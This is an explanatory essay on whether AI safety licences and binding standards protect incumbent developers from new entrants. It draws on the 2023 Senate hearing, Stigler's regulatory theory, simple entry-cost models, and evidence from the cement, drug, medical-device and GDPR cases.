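# Do binding AI safety standards and licences entrench established developers?

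## What does it mean for an AI safety rule to entrench someone?

AI safety rules are duties that governments impose on AI developers, or promises that governments extract from them, to keep the technology from causing serious harm. They make up a small part of AI law. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025 and almost 150 that they enacted, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision-making software. A few concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, and the risk that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control.

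To entrench something is to make it harder to dislodge. Critics who say that AI rules entrench someone usually mean companies. They fear that a rule will protect incumbents, the firms already in the market when it takes effect, from entrants, the firms trying to join that market or move up into its leading group. The fear is reasonable, but people often don't say which sort of rule they mean or what exactly it would protect. They also tend to confuse a rule's effect with the motives of the companies that support or oppose it. A leading company's position on a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is good or whether it would protect that company.

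### From promises to permission

How much a safety rule can shut developers out depends first on how much it demands of them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of options, from self-regulation, which demands the least, to licences, which demand the most.

Voluntary commitments are the least binding kind of AI safety rule. *The Future is Here* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments on managing AI risks in July 2023. A company that breaks such a commitment may embarrass itself, but it does not violate any AI statute.

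The next step up is a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to give the public or a regulator information about its models but does not limit what it can build. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is mainly a law of this type. It requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks.

A binding standard goes further and governs conduct. The law sets a safety requirement and penalises violations, but developers don't need permission in advance. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Discrimination is a very different risk from bioweapons, but the European Union's AI Act puts duties of the same legal form on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues list fines, public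 naming of offenders and, in egregious cases, exclusion from the market as ways to enforce standards.

A licence is official permission that a developer must hold before it may train, use or release a model. The best-known AI example is the 2023 proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that a new US agency issue them. Regulators can require permission at different stages. Drug regulators must approve a medicine before it goes on sale, while US aviation law requires a special certificate just to test an experimental aircraft. Anderljung and colleagues thought AI might need the earlier check too, because a thief can steal a model before its release and because companies use models internally before they sell them. A regulator could also license each company once or each model separately. An established firm that already held a company licence would much prefer the first arrangement.

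A binding standard and a licence differ when a developer believes its model is safe but cannot yet prove it. Under a binding standard, the company can release the model and risk a fine. Under a licence, it has to wait while a rival with approved models already on sale keeps earning. The argument for making it wait is that some harms cannot be undone. Curl and Rozenshtein class licensing as a preventive rule, a type they think is most valuable against irreversible harm. But such rules also require legislators to predict the harm, and they may be too broad.

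### How the dispute began

The American debate over AI licences took shape on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules, as European lawmakers were doing. There was more interest in regulation at the hearing itself. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Senator Dick Durbin remarking that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

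When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specifics, Altman asked for an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape. He did not think the models of 2023 needed licences, only the far more powerful systems he expected later. He wanted the coverage threshold, the line above which the rule applies, set high enough to spare startups, researchers and open-source projects.

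Marcus based his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States. A developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders would examine it. A monitoring agency could then recall a product. He suggested that a developer could release a system to a million or ten million people without outside review, but would need that review before releasing it to a hundred million. Under Marcus's version, a startup could therefore build a powerful model and find its first customers before it needed outside review, while under Altman's version it might need a licence before earning any revenue from the model.

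Montgomery wanted neither at first. IBM's position was that existing agencies should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under questioning, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. The law firm Pillsbury lists four senators, from both parties, who supported the idea of a federal AI agency that day: Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

The people asking for regulation raised the worry about incumbents themselves that same morning. When Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman named a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle and a smaller one could not. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, with rules so heavy that "we just keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, warned that companies would outmaneuver an agency without scientific expertise. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually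 end up under the control of the industries they watch, so Congress should let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more.

*Frontier AI Regulation* developed the idea further later that year. Its 24 contributors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that frontier models are unusually hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model may fail, and copies can spread too widely to be recalled. They wanted governments to start by developing standards and getting a clearer view of what developers were doing. Governments would turn to licensing last, and only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker methods looked inadequate. They wrote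 that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could create burdens out of proportion to the risk.

The paper also warned that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held licences, and that even an expert regulator could strengthen incumbents. Acting too early might cause what it called ossification, where rules become fixed before anyone understands the technology. Its proposed remedies included subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and regular technical updates to the requirements, but it left most details of implementation to others.

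Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, made the early objection that AI licensing is anti-competitive and impractical in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He argued that licences exclude people, because the law bars anyone without one from the activity. He had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and in his experience the commercial ones had created quasi-monopolies, whose owners turned economic power into political power. Licensing AI was impractical, he said, because anyone could download a free open-source model and modify it on a good laptop. He expected "pirate AI" to resemble the pirate radio stations that his agency used to chase.

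Those two complaints are hard to reconcile, because if free models undermine the licensing scheme, it cannot be shutting out many competitors. Both can be true only if the free models stay well behind the licensed ones, so that weaker systems escape the rule while it still excludes people at the frontier. Wheeler did describe open-source models as smaller and less powerful, though good enough for many purposes. The airwaves are also an imperfect precedent. Two stations cannot broadcast on one frequency in the same place without interfering, so a spectrum licence has to exclude somebody, whereas Altman's licence could in principle go to every developer that passed the tests. Wheeler's experience with spectrum is not evidence of how many developers could afford to pass them.

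Wheeler agreed with much of Altman's plan, calling it two-thirds of the right idea. He wanted enforceable standards that covered all AI providers instead of a few large ones, and a new federal agency to police them. He objected to licensing.

### Firms, rules and agencies

Wheeler's account of broadcasting also shows how entrenching a firm differs from entrenching a rule. The government originally attached public obligations to broadcast licences, expecting them to promote a diversity of voices, competition and fairness. At the industry's urging, he wrote, officials gradually weakened or dropped those expectations, while the firms kept their market position and the benefits of their licences.

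A rule can also become hard to repeal without entrenching established companies. Section 230 is the US provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. At the 2023 hearing, several senators from both parties blamed it for the harms of social media, and Blumenthal said he had called for its abolition some fifteen years earlier, but it was still law. A website that opened on the day of the hearing had the same shield as Facebook. It is debatable how much the largest platforms gained from the provision, but it did not reserve the market for them. Legislators could likewise write an AI safety test into a statute and never find the votes to replace it after researchers had devised a better one.

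An institution's authority is a third thing that can become hard to shift. The FCC sets technical criteria for any device that emits a radio signal, and Wheeler's favourite example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet them. The criteria covered the signal's effects, not the toy's design. A rival toymaker could sell its own talking puppet if it met the same criteria, and the FCC could revise them. But the agency's role stayed fixed, because every manufacturer had to satisfy the FCC and could not choose another regulator.

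A remedy for one kind of entrenchment may do nothing for the others. For example, a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, makes a rule easier to remove. But companies that the rule protected for five years still keep whatever lead they built up.

### Capture, concentration and the right comparison

Marcus's warning at the hearing combined two separate ideas, regulatory capture and entrenchment. Regulatory capture is the steering of rules or regulators towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. Entrenchment is a result, and it can come about without improper influence. Suppose that independent scientists draft a testing requirement, every large AI company lobbies against it, and the legislature passes it anyway. If the tests cost ten million dollars whatever the size of the developer, they will burden a startup far more than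 a large company, so the rule protects large companies even though nobody captured it. Capture also happens without entrenchment. A captured regulator that stops enforcing the rules benefits the whole industry, including new entrants, while the public bears the risk.

The fact that a market has few firms also doesn't show that a rule is to blame. Booker complained in 2023 of massive corporate concentration, pointing to OpenAI's backing from Microsoft and to Google's own models, when the United States had no AI licensing requirement. Altman told him that few companies would be able to train true frontier models "just because of the resources required". Altman had an interest in that explanation, but Curl and Rozenshtein cite a 2023 working paper by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek that also found that the market for the most advanced models tends towards concentration and natural monopoly, in which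 one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Korinek also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Market dominance may also lead to favourable rules. Curl and Rozenshtein report the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that highly concentrated industries acquire outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. On that view, the firms are dominant before the rules favour them, and someone who studies the industry only afterwards may mistakenly conclude that the rules caused the dominance.

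A safety rule entrenches a developer if it makes that developer harder to dislodge than it would have been without the rule. Counting companies before and after a law passes settles little, because the market would have changed anyway. Training costs might have driven out half the developers, or an accident might have produced a panicked and much harsher law. Suppose five companies train frontier models when a licence takes effect, and the same five do so three years later. If two or three challengers would have broken in without the licence, it protected the five. If two of the five would have collapsed and left three giants in charge, the licence may have kept the market more open than it would have been, perhaps because it came with a subsidy for smaller applicants. The same test applies to a clause in a statute or to an agency's powers.

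## How could a safety rule protect the firms already in the market?

A fixed compliance cost, such as a ten-million-dollar test required of every developer, is hardest on small firms. Even rules that do good on balance can have this side effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug regulation, where proving a medicine safe is so expensive that large, established firms cope far better than small innovators.

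An unequal burden doesn't automatically protect anyone, though. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so a firm that has paid it has little reason to change its prices. The fixed cost matters when a firm decides whether to enter or stay in the market.

### Three firms or five

Suppose several firms sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to sell. The buyer who values it most would pay 60 more than a unit costs to make, and each extra unit on the market lowers the price by one. With n identical firms, each sells 60/(n+1) units and makes 60/(n+1) on every unit, so it earns (60/(n+1))² before fixed costs. A monopolist earns 900, two firms earn 400 each, three earn 225 each, four earn 144 each and five earn 100 each.

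Entering the market costs 100, which a firm can't recover if it leaves. Firms enter until there are five, and each just breaks even. A sixth would lose money, because its entry would reduce each firm's earnings to about 73.

Now suppose a rule with a compliance cost of 60 takes effect when only three firms have entered. A fourth would earn 144 but have to pay 160, so it stays out. The three firms keep earning 225 each, whereas further entry would have cut that to 100. Even if they must pay the 60 too, they are left with 165, which is still more than 100. Buyers lose because the price stays 15 above unit cost instead of falling to 10 above it.

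The rule protects these three firms because they have already paid the 100 to enter. They can't recover it by leaving, so they need only compare 225 with 60. The fourth firm hasn't yet spent its 100, so it has to compare 144 with 160.

If the rule is in place before any firm enters, every firm faces the full 160. Three still enter and buyers pay the same high price, so the rule has made the market more concentrated. But it hasn't favoured any particular company, because each of the three paid what a fourth would have had to pay, and any firm could have been among them. They come out 65 ahead only because the number of firms has to be whole. With a compliance cost of 125, three firms would enter and break even.

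A rule can also come too late to benefit incumbents. If all five firms are already in the market when it arrives, they all stay, because 100 still covers the 60 cost, but each is 60 poorer and there was no sixth firm to keep out. Those five would have good reason to oppose the rule, even though it would make them harder to replace. A newcomer would otherwise enter whenever one of the five failed, but under the rule nobody would enter until only two were left.

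| When the rule arrives | Firms | Each earns | After compliance | After entry cost too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Three firms in, only newcomers pay | 3 | 225 | 225 | 125 |
| Three firms in, everyone pays | 3 | 225 | 165 | 65 |
| Five firms in, everyone pays | 5 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Before anyone enters | 3 | 225 | 165 | 65 |

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that in a wide range of models a firm can profit from a compliance cost that it also has to pay. This is because each rival's exit adds more to the survivors' earnings than the one before. In the example, going from five firms to four adds 44 to each survivor's earnings, going from four to three adds 81, and going from two to one adds 500. A firm that could set the compliance cost, and was sure to be the survivor, would raise it until no rivals were left. Here a cost just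 above 400 would be enough, and the last firm would still keep nearly 500. Hviid and Olczak find that the strategy can work even for a firm whose own fixed costs rise by more than its rivals', or one that is somewhat less efficient than the rival it drives out, provided the rivals believe that the firm will stay.

Frontier AI only partly fits the example. The leading developers have already spent heavily, but models become outdated quickly, so an incumbent has to keep paying for new training runs. Its head start is what it doesn't need to acquire again, such as data centres, experienced staff and a customer base. The smaller that head start is, the more the situation resembles one in which the rule took effect before any firm had entered the market.

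A market with five firms is not always better than one with three. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, study this same kind of market and find that free entry tends to bring in too many firms, because a newcomer counts the sales it takes from others as a gain. In the example, buyers' gains plus firms' profits, minus entry costs, total 1,250 with five firms and about 1,388 with three. Mankiw and Whinston conclude that a government could improve such a market by charging for entry, for instance with a licensing fee. But a fee only moves money to the treasury, while compliance work uses up resources. If each of the three firms uses up 60 on compliance, their total drops to about 1,208, which is below the five-firm total, and the rule has to make up the difference in safety. The case for fewer firms also weakens when products differ, since each newcomer then adds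 variety that buyers value, and the calculation leaves out anything a newcomer might invent.

### Costs that fall on rivals

The rule discussed so far costs every firm the same, but a rule can also cost some firms much more than others. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways a large firm can hurt a competitor. It can cut its prices until the competitor leaves the market, but then it loses money immediately for the sake of later profits that may never come. Or it can raise the competitor's costs. This pays immediately, because a rival with higher costs sells less even if it stays in the market. The large firm doesn't need more money than its rival to do this, and the cost increase can be hard to undo. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

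Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm gains from a rule that raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, and a 1% price rise cuts demand by 1% and makes the small firms produce 2% more. A rule that adds $10 to the small firms' cost of an extra unit then raises the price by about $5, if the dominant firm holds its own output steady. The dominant firm gains as long as its average cost rises by less than $5. If buyers could easily switch to something else, the price would rise less and the dominant firm might not gain.

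If a rule raises costs that grow with output, a firm typically gains only when the rule hurts its rivals more than it hurts the firm. Safety tests before a release are mostly fixed costs, so Hviid and Olczak's result is more relevant to them. A rule that made developers screen every query would be closer to Salop and Scheffman's case.

Costs most easily become unequal when the government models the standard on what incumbents already do. Regulators have an innocent reason to copy leading firms, which may know the most about what works. But if the law requires a testing procedure that the three incumbents already run, they pay nothing extra and keep the whole 225. A newcomer with a different but equally safe method must either build the incumbents' procedure as well or persuade the regulator to accept its own. The danger grows if the procedure relies on an incumbent's own software. Wasi, Islam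 and colleagues (2026) want common technical standards for AI, but warn in *Position* that incumbents have turned such standards into trade barriers before, partly by tying them to proprietary tools.

### Stigler's theory

The most influential explanation of why a legislature would pass a rule that protects incumbents came from the Chicago economist George Stigler in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he treated regulation as a service that industries seek from government. "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which also benefits most from how it is designed and run. He accepted that governments sometimes impose rules that burden an industry, but thought these were exceptions.

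Government can use its power to coerce on an industry's behalf. Stigler listed four things that an industry might want from government: cash subsidies, control over entry, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. A cash subsidy attracts new firms that then claim a share of it, unless the industry can keep them out. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

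The industry gives politicians votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, in return for protection. Far more people usually bear the cost than benefit, but each loses too little to make finding out about it worthwhile. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year and was sure that informed voters would reject them in a direct vote.

Stigler also showed how a rule with a respectable public purpose could serve private interests. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and heavy trucks do damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, and 14,000 pounds if it served only one, although the number of stations made no difference to how much a load damaged the road. Comparing states, Stigler found looser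 limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks couldn't easily take from them, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A legislator concerned only with the public interest would also have considered the quality of the roads, so the result reflects a mixture of the two motives. Stigler's other test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, which he said were not robust.

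An essay in ProMarket, published fifty years after Stigler's article, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites the line about regulation being acquired "as a rule". Peltzman defends Stigler's broader insights in a less absolute form. Stigler's theory predicts that those inside an industry will be protected from those outside it, and the insiders may include second-rank firms. This isn't quite the claim, often read into the theory, that regulation serves the largest companies. Stigler thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest. Readers now associate him with the phrase "regulatory capture", but he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory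 of Economic Regulation"*.

Even if Stigler was right about most regulation, whether a particular AI rule is an exception depends on what it requires and whom it would keep out.

### Getting permission

Licences control entry most directly, and they can protect incumbents without any compliance cost. One way is grandfathering, which exempts existing firms or products from a rule that newcomers must meet. Stigler's figures show that by October 1936, after the United States began licensing interstate truckers, firms had filed nearly 83,000 applications under the grandfather provision and about 1,700 new ones. The number of carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, while trucking grew and newcomers kept applying.

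In the entry example, grandfathering saves each of the three incumbents 60 but doesn't affect the fourth firm, which stays out either way. A much more expensive rule would make the exemption matter for survival. If compliance cost 250, three firms earning 225 each could not all stay in business without it. Strict rules without exemptions can remove incumbents too. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), overly strict regulation may force the company that provides a language model out of the market. An exemption for AI models already on sale would lose its value as those models aged, while one for existing companies could last as long as the companies did.

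Waiting for approval also costs money. Stigler cites the economist Robert Gerwig's finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because of the expense and delay of federal reviews. A startup that spends $20 million a month needs another $180 million to survive a nine-month wait, while an incumbent can support itself with existing sales. If the regulator has to approve every new model, the incumbent's next release is also delayed, so it loses some sales, but this doesn't threaten its survival.

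Established developers may also get through the licensing queue faster. An examiner who has already approved four models from one company knows its documents, its testing methods and whom to call with a question. A first application from an unknown company takes longer to read, particularly if the model works in an unfamiliar way. This can happen without corruption, because a cautious official with too many files will naturally finish the easy ones first. A regulator could counter this by setting the same deadline for every applicant or giving first-time applicants extra help. It is hard to say in advance how strong the effect would be in AI.

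Investors may also refuse to fund a newcomer if they can't predict whether it will get a licence. Suppose that compliance is free, but the regulator can refuse a licence after the newcomer has spent its 100. With a licence, the fourth firm would earn 144. If its investors see a one-in-three chance of refusal, they expect to get back only 96, less than the 100 spent, so they don't invest. The incumbents already have licences and don't face this risk. A clear rule with published criteria reduces the problem, and investors may prefer it to no rule at all if they expect a law passed in a panic after the next accident. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early evidence from AI, including investment flows, contradicts the claim that safety oversight must reduce competitiveness, although it accepts that badly designed rules can be a hindrance. But total investment in the sector doesn't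 show whether new firms are entering, because all of the money could be going to companies that are already in the lead.

### Standards that help newcomers

The argument so far assumes that a safety standard adds costs without benefiting buyers. Dropping that assumption can reverse the result. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they will pay only for average quality. The better sellers then leave, which lowers the average and drives out more of them. George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using used cars to illustrate a point about markets in general. Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) that a minimum standard can help.

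A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Sellers offer products that cost them between $0 and $90 to supply, spread evenly over that range, and buyers value each product at one and a half times its cost. If every seller took part, the average cost would be $45 and buyers would pay $67.50. Sellers with higher costs than that would leave, which would lower the average and therefore what buyers would offer, and this would repeat until the market collapsed. A minimum standard that excluded products costing less than $30 would prevent this. The remaining sellers' costs would average $60, so buyers would pay $90, enough to cover even the highest-cost seller. Raising the standard to $60 would still leave a working market, but it would needlessly exclude sellers with costs between $30 and $60, whose products were worth more to buyers than they cost to make.

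An AI startup could benefit in the same way. A bank that wants a reliable model may choose a famous developer only because it can't check an unknown one. If both have passed the same test, the startup's lack of reputation matters less. This argument extends Leland's model, in which sellers have no reputations and buyers can't tell them apart.

The blog Healthcare Economist, working through Leland's mathematics, explains that licensing helps most when buyers care a great deal about quality and don't cut back much as prices rise, and when good quality is cheap to provide. It adds that certification, which informs buyers without banning anyone, would probably be better where it is feasible. Leland warned that standards are likely to be too high if the industry sets them. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that licensing is not always desirable under a different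 assumption about suppliers' costs, so the case for some minimum standard is less general than Leland thought.

Another difficulty with frontier AI is that the buyers may not be the people at risk. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have been its customers. A test for that danger may well be worth having, but a bank would learn little from it about whether the model will do its accounts properly, so passing the test does less for a startup's sales.

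A minimum standard can also sharpen price competition. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that choose a level of quality and then compete on price. They prefer to sell products of different quality, one good and expensive, the other basic and cheap, because similar products lead to price wars. A standard makes the seller of the basic product improve it. The top seller then improves its own product, but can't fully restore the gap. Because the products are now closer in quality, prices fall relative to quality, and every consumer gains, including those who were already buying above the standard.

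The result depends on whether firms compete on quantity or price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that if they compete on quantity, as in the entry example, a mild standard reduces total welfare. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, explain that consumers as a group still gain, but both firms lose, and their combined loss exceeds that gain. Under price competition, the weaker firm can benefit because the rule commits it to better quality. In Napel and Oldehaver's version of the quantity model, the weaker firm chooses a little over a third of the leader's quality when there is no rule, and a standard at about twice the quality it would otherwise choose eliminates its profit. They add that even a standard that does harm in this way may be worthwhile if it makes it harder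 for the two firms to collude.

AI developers could fall under either model. They are in effect choosing quantities if computing capacity is scarce and takes years to build, and are more likely to compete on price if it is plentiful. A moderate standard doesn't help the leading firm in either model, because both start with two firms and neither firm leaves. The entry example is about whether another firm enters at all, and sharper price competition discourages entry because the new firm has to earn back what it spent on getting in. *Regulating quality by regulating quantity* models entry with a sunk cost. In that model, a regulator does better to limit the incumbent's output than to impose a minimum standard, because the limit shields the new firm from price competition and makes investing in quality worthwhile.

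### One standard or several

A common standard may also replace several conflicting ones. Wasi and colleagues describe how the same AI system can count as low-risk in one jurisdiction and high-risk in another, so its developer has to repeat assessments. They say this burdens small and medium-sized firms disproportionately and favours large incumbents, but they cite earlier work for this and don't measure the effect themselves.

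The reasoning is sound, at least for fixed costs. The fourth firm would earn 144 and must spend 100 to enter, so it can afford up to 44 for compliance. If three governments each require a different test costing 20, the firm would have to pay 60, so it stays out. If all three accept the same test, it pays 20 and enters. It could even afford a stricter common test costing 40. The incumbents also save money with the common test costing 20, but they lose more to the new competitor. Each keeps 124 with four firms in the market, compared with 165 with three firms and separate tests.

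A common test saves a company money only if it costs less than the separate tests combined and the company wants to sell in several places. A startup with customers in a single country saves nothing, and would be worse off if the common standard were stricter than the one it already had to meet.

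## What happened to competition in other industries after licences and safety rules arrived?

The American cement industry went through something close to the three-firm example. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, and the amendments made anyone building a new cement plant pay a cost that the owners of existing plants didn't. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, estimated who gained and who lost.

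Cement is heavy and cheap, so plants sell most of it within 200 miles and compete in regional markets. The median market has four firms. The amendments required every plant that emitted a lot of pollution to get an operating permit, which the industry expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. From the outset, companies building a new plant also had to pay roughly another $5 million to $10 million for environmental tests and certification. But the Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to issue the final limits on the newly regulated pollutants, and as of 2009 Ryan knew of no firm that had changed how it made cement because of the amendments.

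In data from 1980 to 1999, Ryan counted 15 entries before the amendments and four after. Exits also fell, from 51 to six, so the raw counts don't show whether the law had an effect. He therefore built a model in which each firm decides whether to enter, expand or leave based on what it expects its rivals to do, and estimated the costs that would explain the firms' actual decisions. The estimated average cost of entering a market rose by 22%, from about $183 million to about $223 million. He found no significant change in the cost of producing cement or adding capacity.

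He then simulated a typical market under the old and new entry costs, starting with two established firms and two that might join them. Under the new cost, the market had four firms 40% less often. The price rose by about $1.44 a ton, or 2%, and buyers lost about $63 million in present value. The largest firm gained about $33 million, several times what its permit would have cost. An ordinary cost study would have shown a loss for this firm because it would have counted only the permit.

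When Ryan started the simulation with an empty market, the firms' profits fell by about $11 million. They had to pay the higher entry cost, and competition among them eliminated any gain from having fewer rivals. As in the three-firm example, only a company already in the market when the rule arrives benefits.

These estimates are rough. The standard errors for the largest firm's gain and the nationwide loss of $810 million are each more than half the estimate. Ryan left out the benefits of cleaner air, which were the purpose of the law, and assumed that demand for cement doesn't grow. He found that the average entry cost rose by about $40 million, at least four times the industry's engineering estimates for certification. But his measure of entry costs includes anything that discouraged builders after 1990 and isn't explained elsewhere in the model, so certification may be responsible for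 only part of the rise.

### Waiting in line for drug approval

Drug companies face delays as well as costs. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues, 2010) examines 1,080 new drugs submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. The later a drug came in the order of treatments for a disease, the longer its review took. A drug one standard deviation later in that order waited 3.6 months longer. The order is measured on a logarithmic scale, so moving from second place to fourth counts as much as moving from tenth to twentieth.

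Pressure from patients seems to explain the FDA's quicker reviews of early drugs better than favouritism towards established companies does. Differences between diseases influenced the pattern much more than differences between companies. Patients with an untreated disease have good reason to press the FDA for a first drug, and the pressure eases once they have one. Carpenter and colleagues call this consumer co-optation. Their model predicts that early drugs will get quicker reviews even when later ones are better, which gives the first company some protection even if it hasn't captured the regulator.

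The effect is small from one drug to the next. Stern's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), summarises Carpenter's finding as a delay of just over a week for the second drug compared with the first. Stern repeated the analysis with 693 drugs submitted between 1977 and 2007 and found that each drug's review took about 2% longer than that of the drug before it. At that rate, the tenth drug waits about a fifth longer than the first.

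In a thesis at Emory University, Xin Yan found that the first company in a drug market holds a market share about 23 percentage points higher than its followers' during their first five years. Followers that arrive within two years reduce that lead, and those that take longer fall further behind. A few extra weeks of review therefore matter less than the years a company may spend developing its drug, unless those weeks add to a long delay.

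Carpenter's sample contains only drugs that won approval, so it can't show how many companies never applied because they expected the review to take too long or cost too much. If the smallest companies were the most likely to give up, the measured delay would understate how much the system protects large ones.

### When the first company waits longest

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the next one. She roughly estimates that this delay costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

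The thesis version of Stern's study covers 847 devices, including pacemakers and breast implants, in 249 product categories. Stern found that new technology explained little of the longer wait for the first device in a category. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned defibrillators into new product categories. The first devices in those categories also waited longer for approval, although the FDA already understood how defibrillators worked.

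Knowing what an application should contain mattered more. Companies first asked the FDA to approve drug-coated stents, small tubes that keep an artery open, in 2002. The agency published its approval criteria in 2008, after it had approved four. Stern studied nine types of device for which the FDA issued such guidance and found that reviews were about 40%, or 6.1 months, shorter afterwards. The FDA may have waited to publish until its staff were comfortable with a device, so some of the improvement might have come anyway.

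Slow reviews of pioneering devices help the companies that follow, because the regulator learns how to assess such devices at the first applicant's expense. The delays also influence which companies are willing to go first. Among heart-device makers, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how Stern defined "constrained". Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval in 2002 for a device to shrink enlarged hearts, but the FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

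In her thesis, Stern also studied the votes of more than 1,500 outside experts at 110 FDA meetings on new products. Experts with financial conflicts of interest were 18% more likely to vote for a new device, mainly because they supported products from *competitors* of the companies they had ties to. A plausible reason is that once the FDA has approved a rival's device, the next company can get approval more easily. She found no such difference for drugs. So even where financial ties influence experts' votes, the result may be a more open market.

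The most direct recent evidence comes from medical device rules that the FDA loosened. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of device that the agency deregulated with types that it didn't. After deregulation, more firms entered and the prices of procedures using the devices fell. Firms also introduced more and better products, and the increase was largest among small firms and firms with little regulatory experience. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count. But the FDA had deregulated established types of device, so the result applies best to products whose risks a regulator already knows well.

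Europe's newer medical device rules have drawn many complaints about delay. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until 2026, evidence that these delays reduce innovation came largely from self-reports. One of the two studies from that year modelled how a long review uses up a product's patent protection, which runs from the date of filing. It estimated that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort by about 13%. AI models lose their value much faster than patents do, so a delay of the same length could use up more of an AI product's useful life.

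### Privacy law and the big vendors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since May 2018, is a binding standard rather than a licence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside technology vendors they used for jobs such as advertising and measuring audiences. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

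Concentration here means the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. A market of four vendors with 25% each scores 2,500, while a market where one vendor has 70% and three have 10% each scores 5,200. A vendor can gain share while losing customers if its rivals lose a larger proportion of theirs.

Large vendors gained under the GDPR even though it gave no company an exemption or an exclusive right. Concentration rose because of the choices websites made. An earlier draft by Johnson and colleagues linked the rise to vendors owned by Google and Facebook, and found that the consent requests sites showed their visitors did not cause it. A website has to choose vendors that will handle personal data lawfully. If it can't easily check a small vendor's practices, dropping that vendor is the cautious choice, even when the vendor has broken no rule.

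In another version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues report that the GDPR's overall effects on vendor use and concentration disappeared by the end of 2018. The effects persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. Measuring only the first week would have greatly overstated how far the GDPR entrenched large vendors in general.

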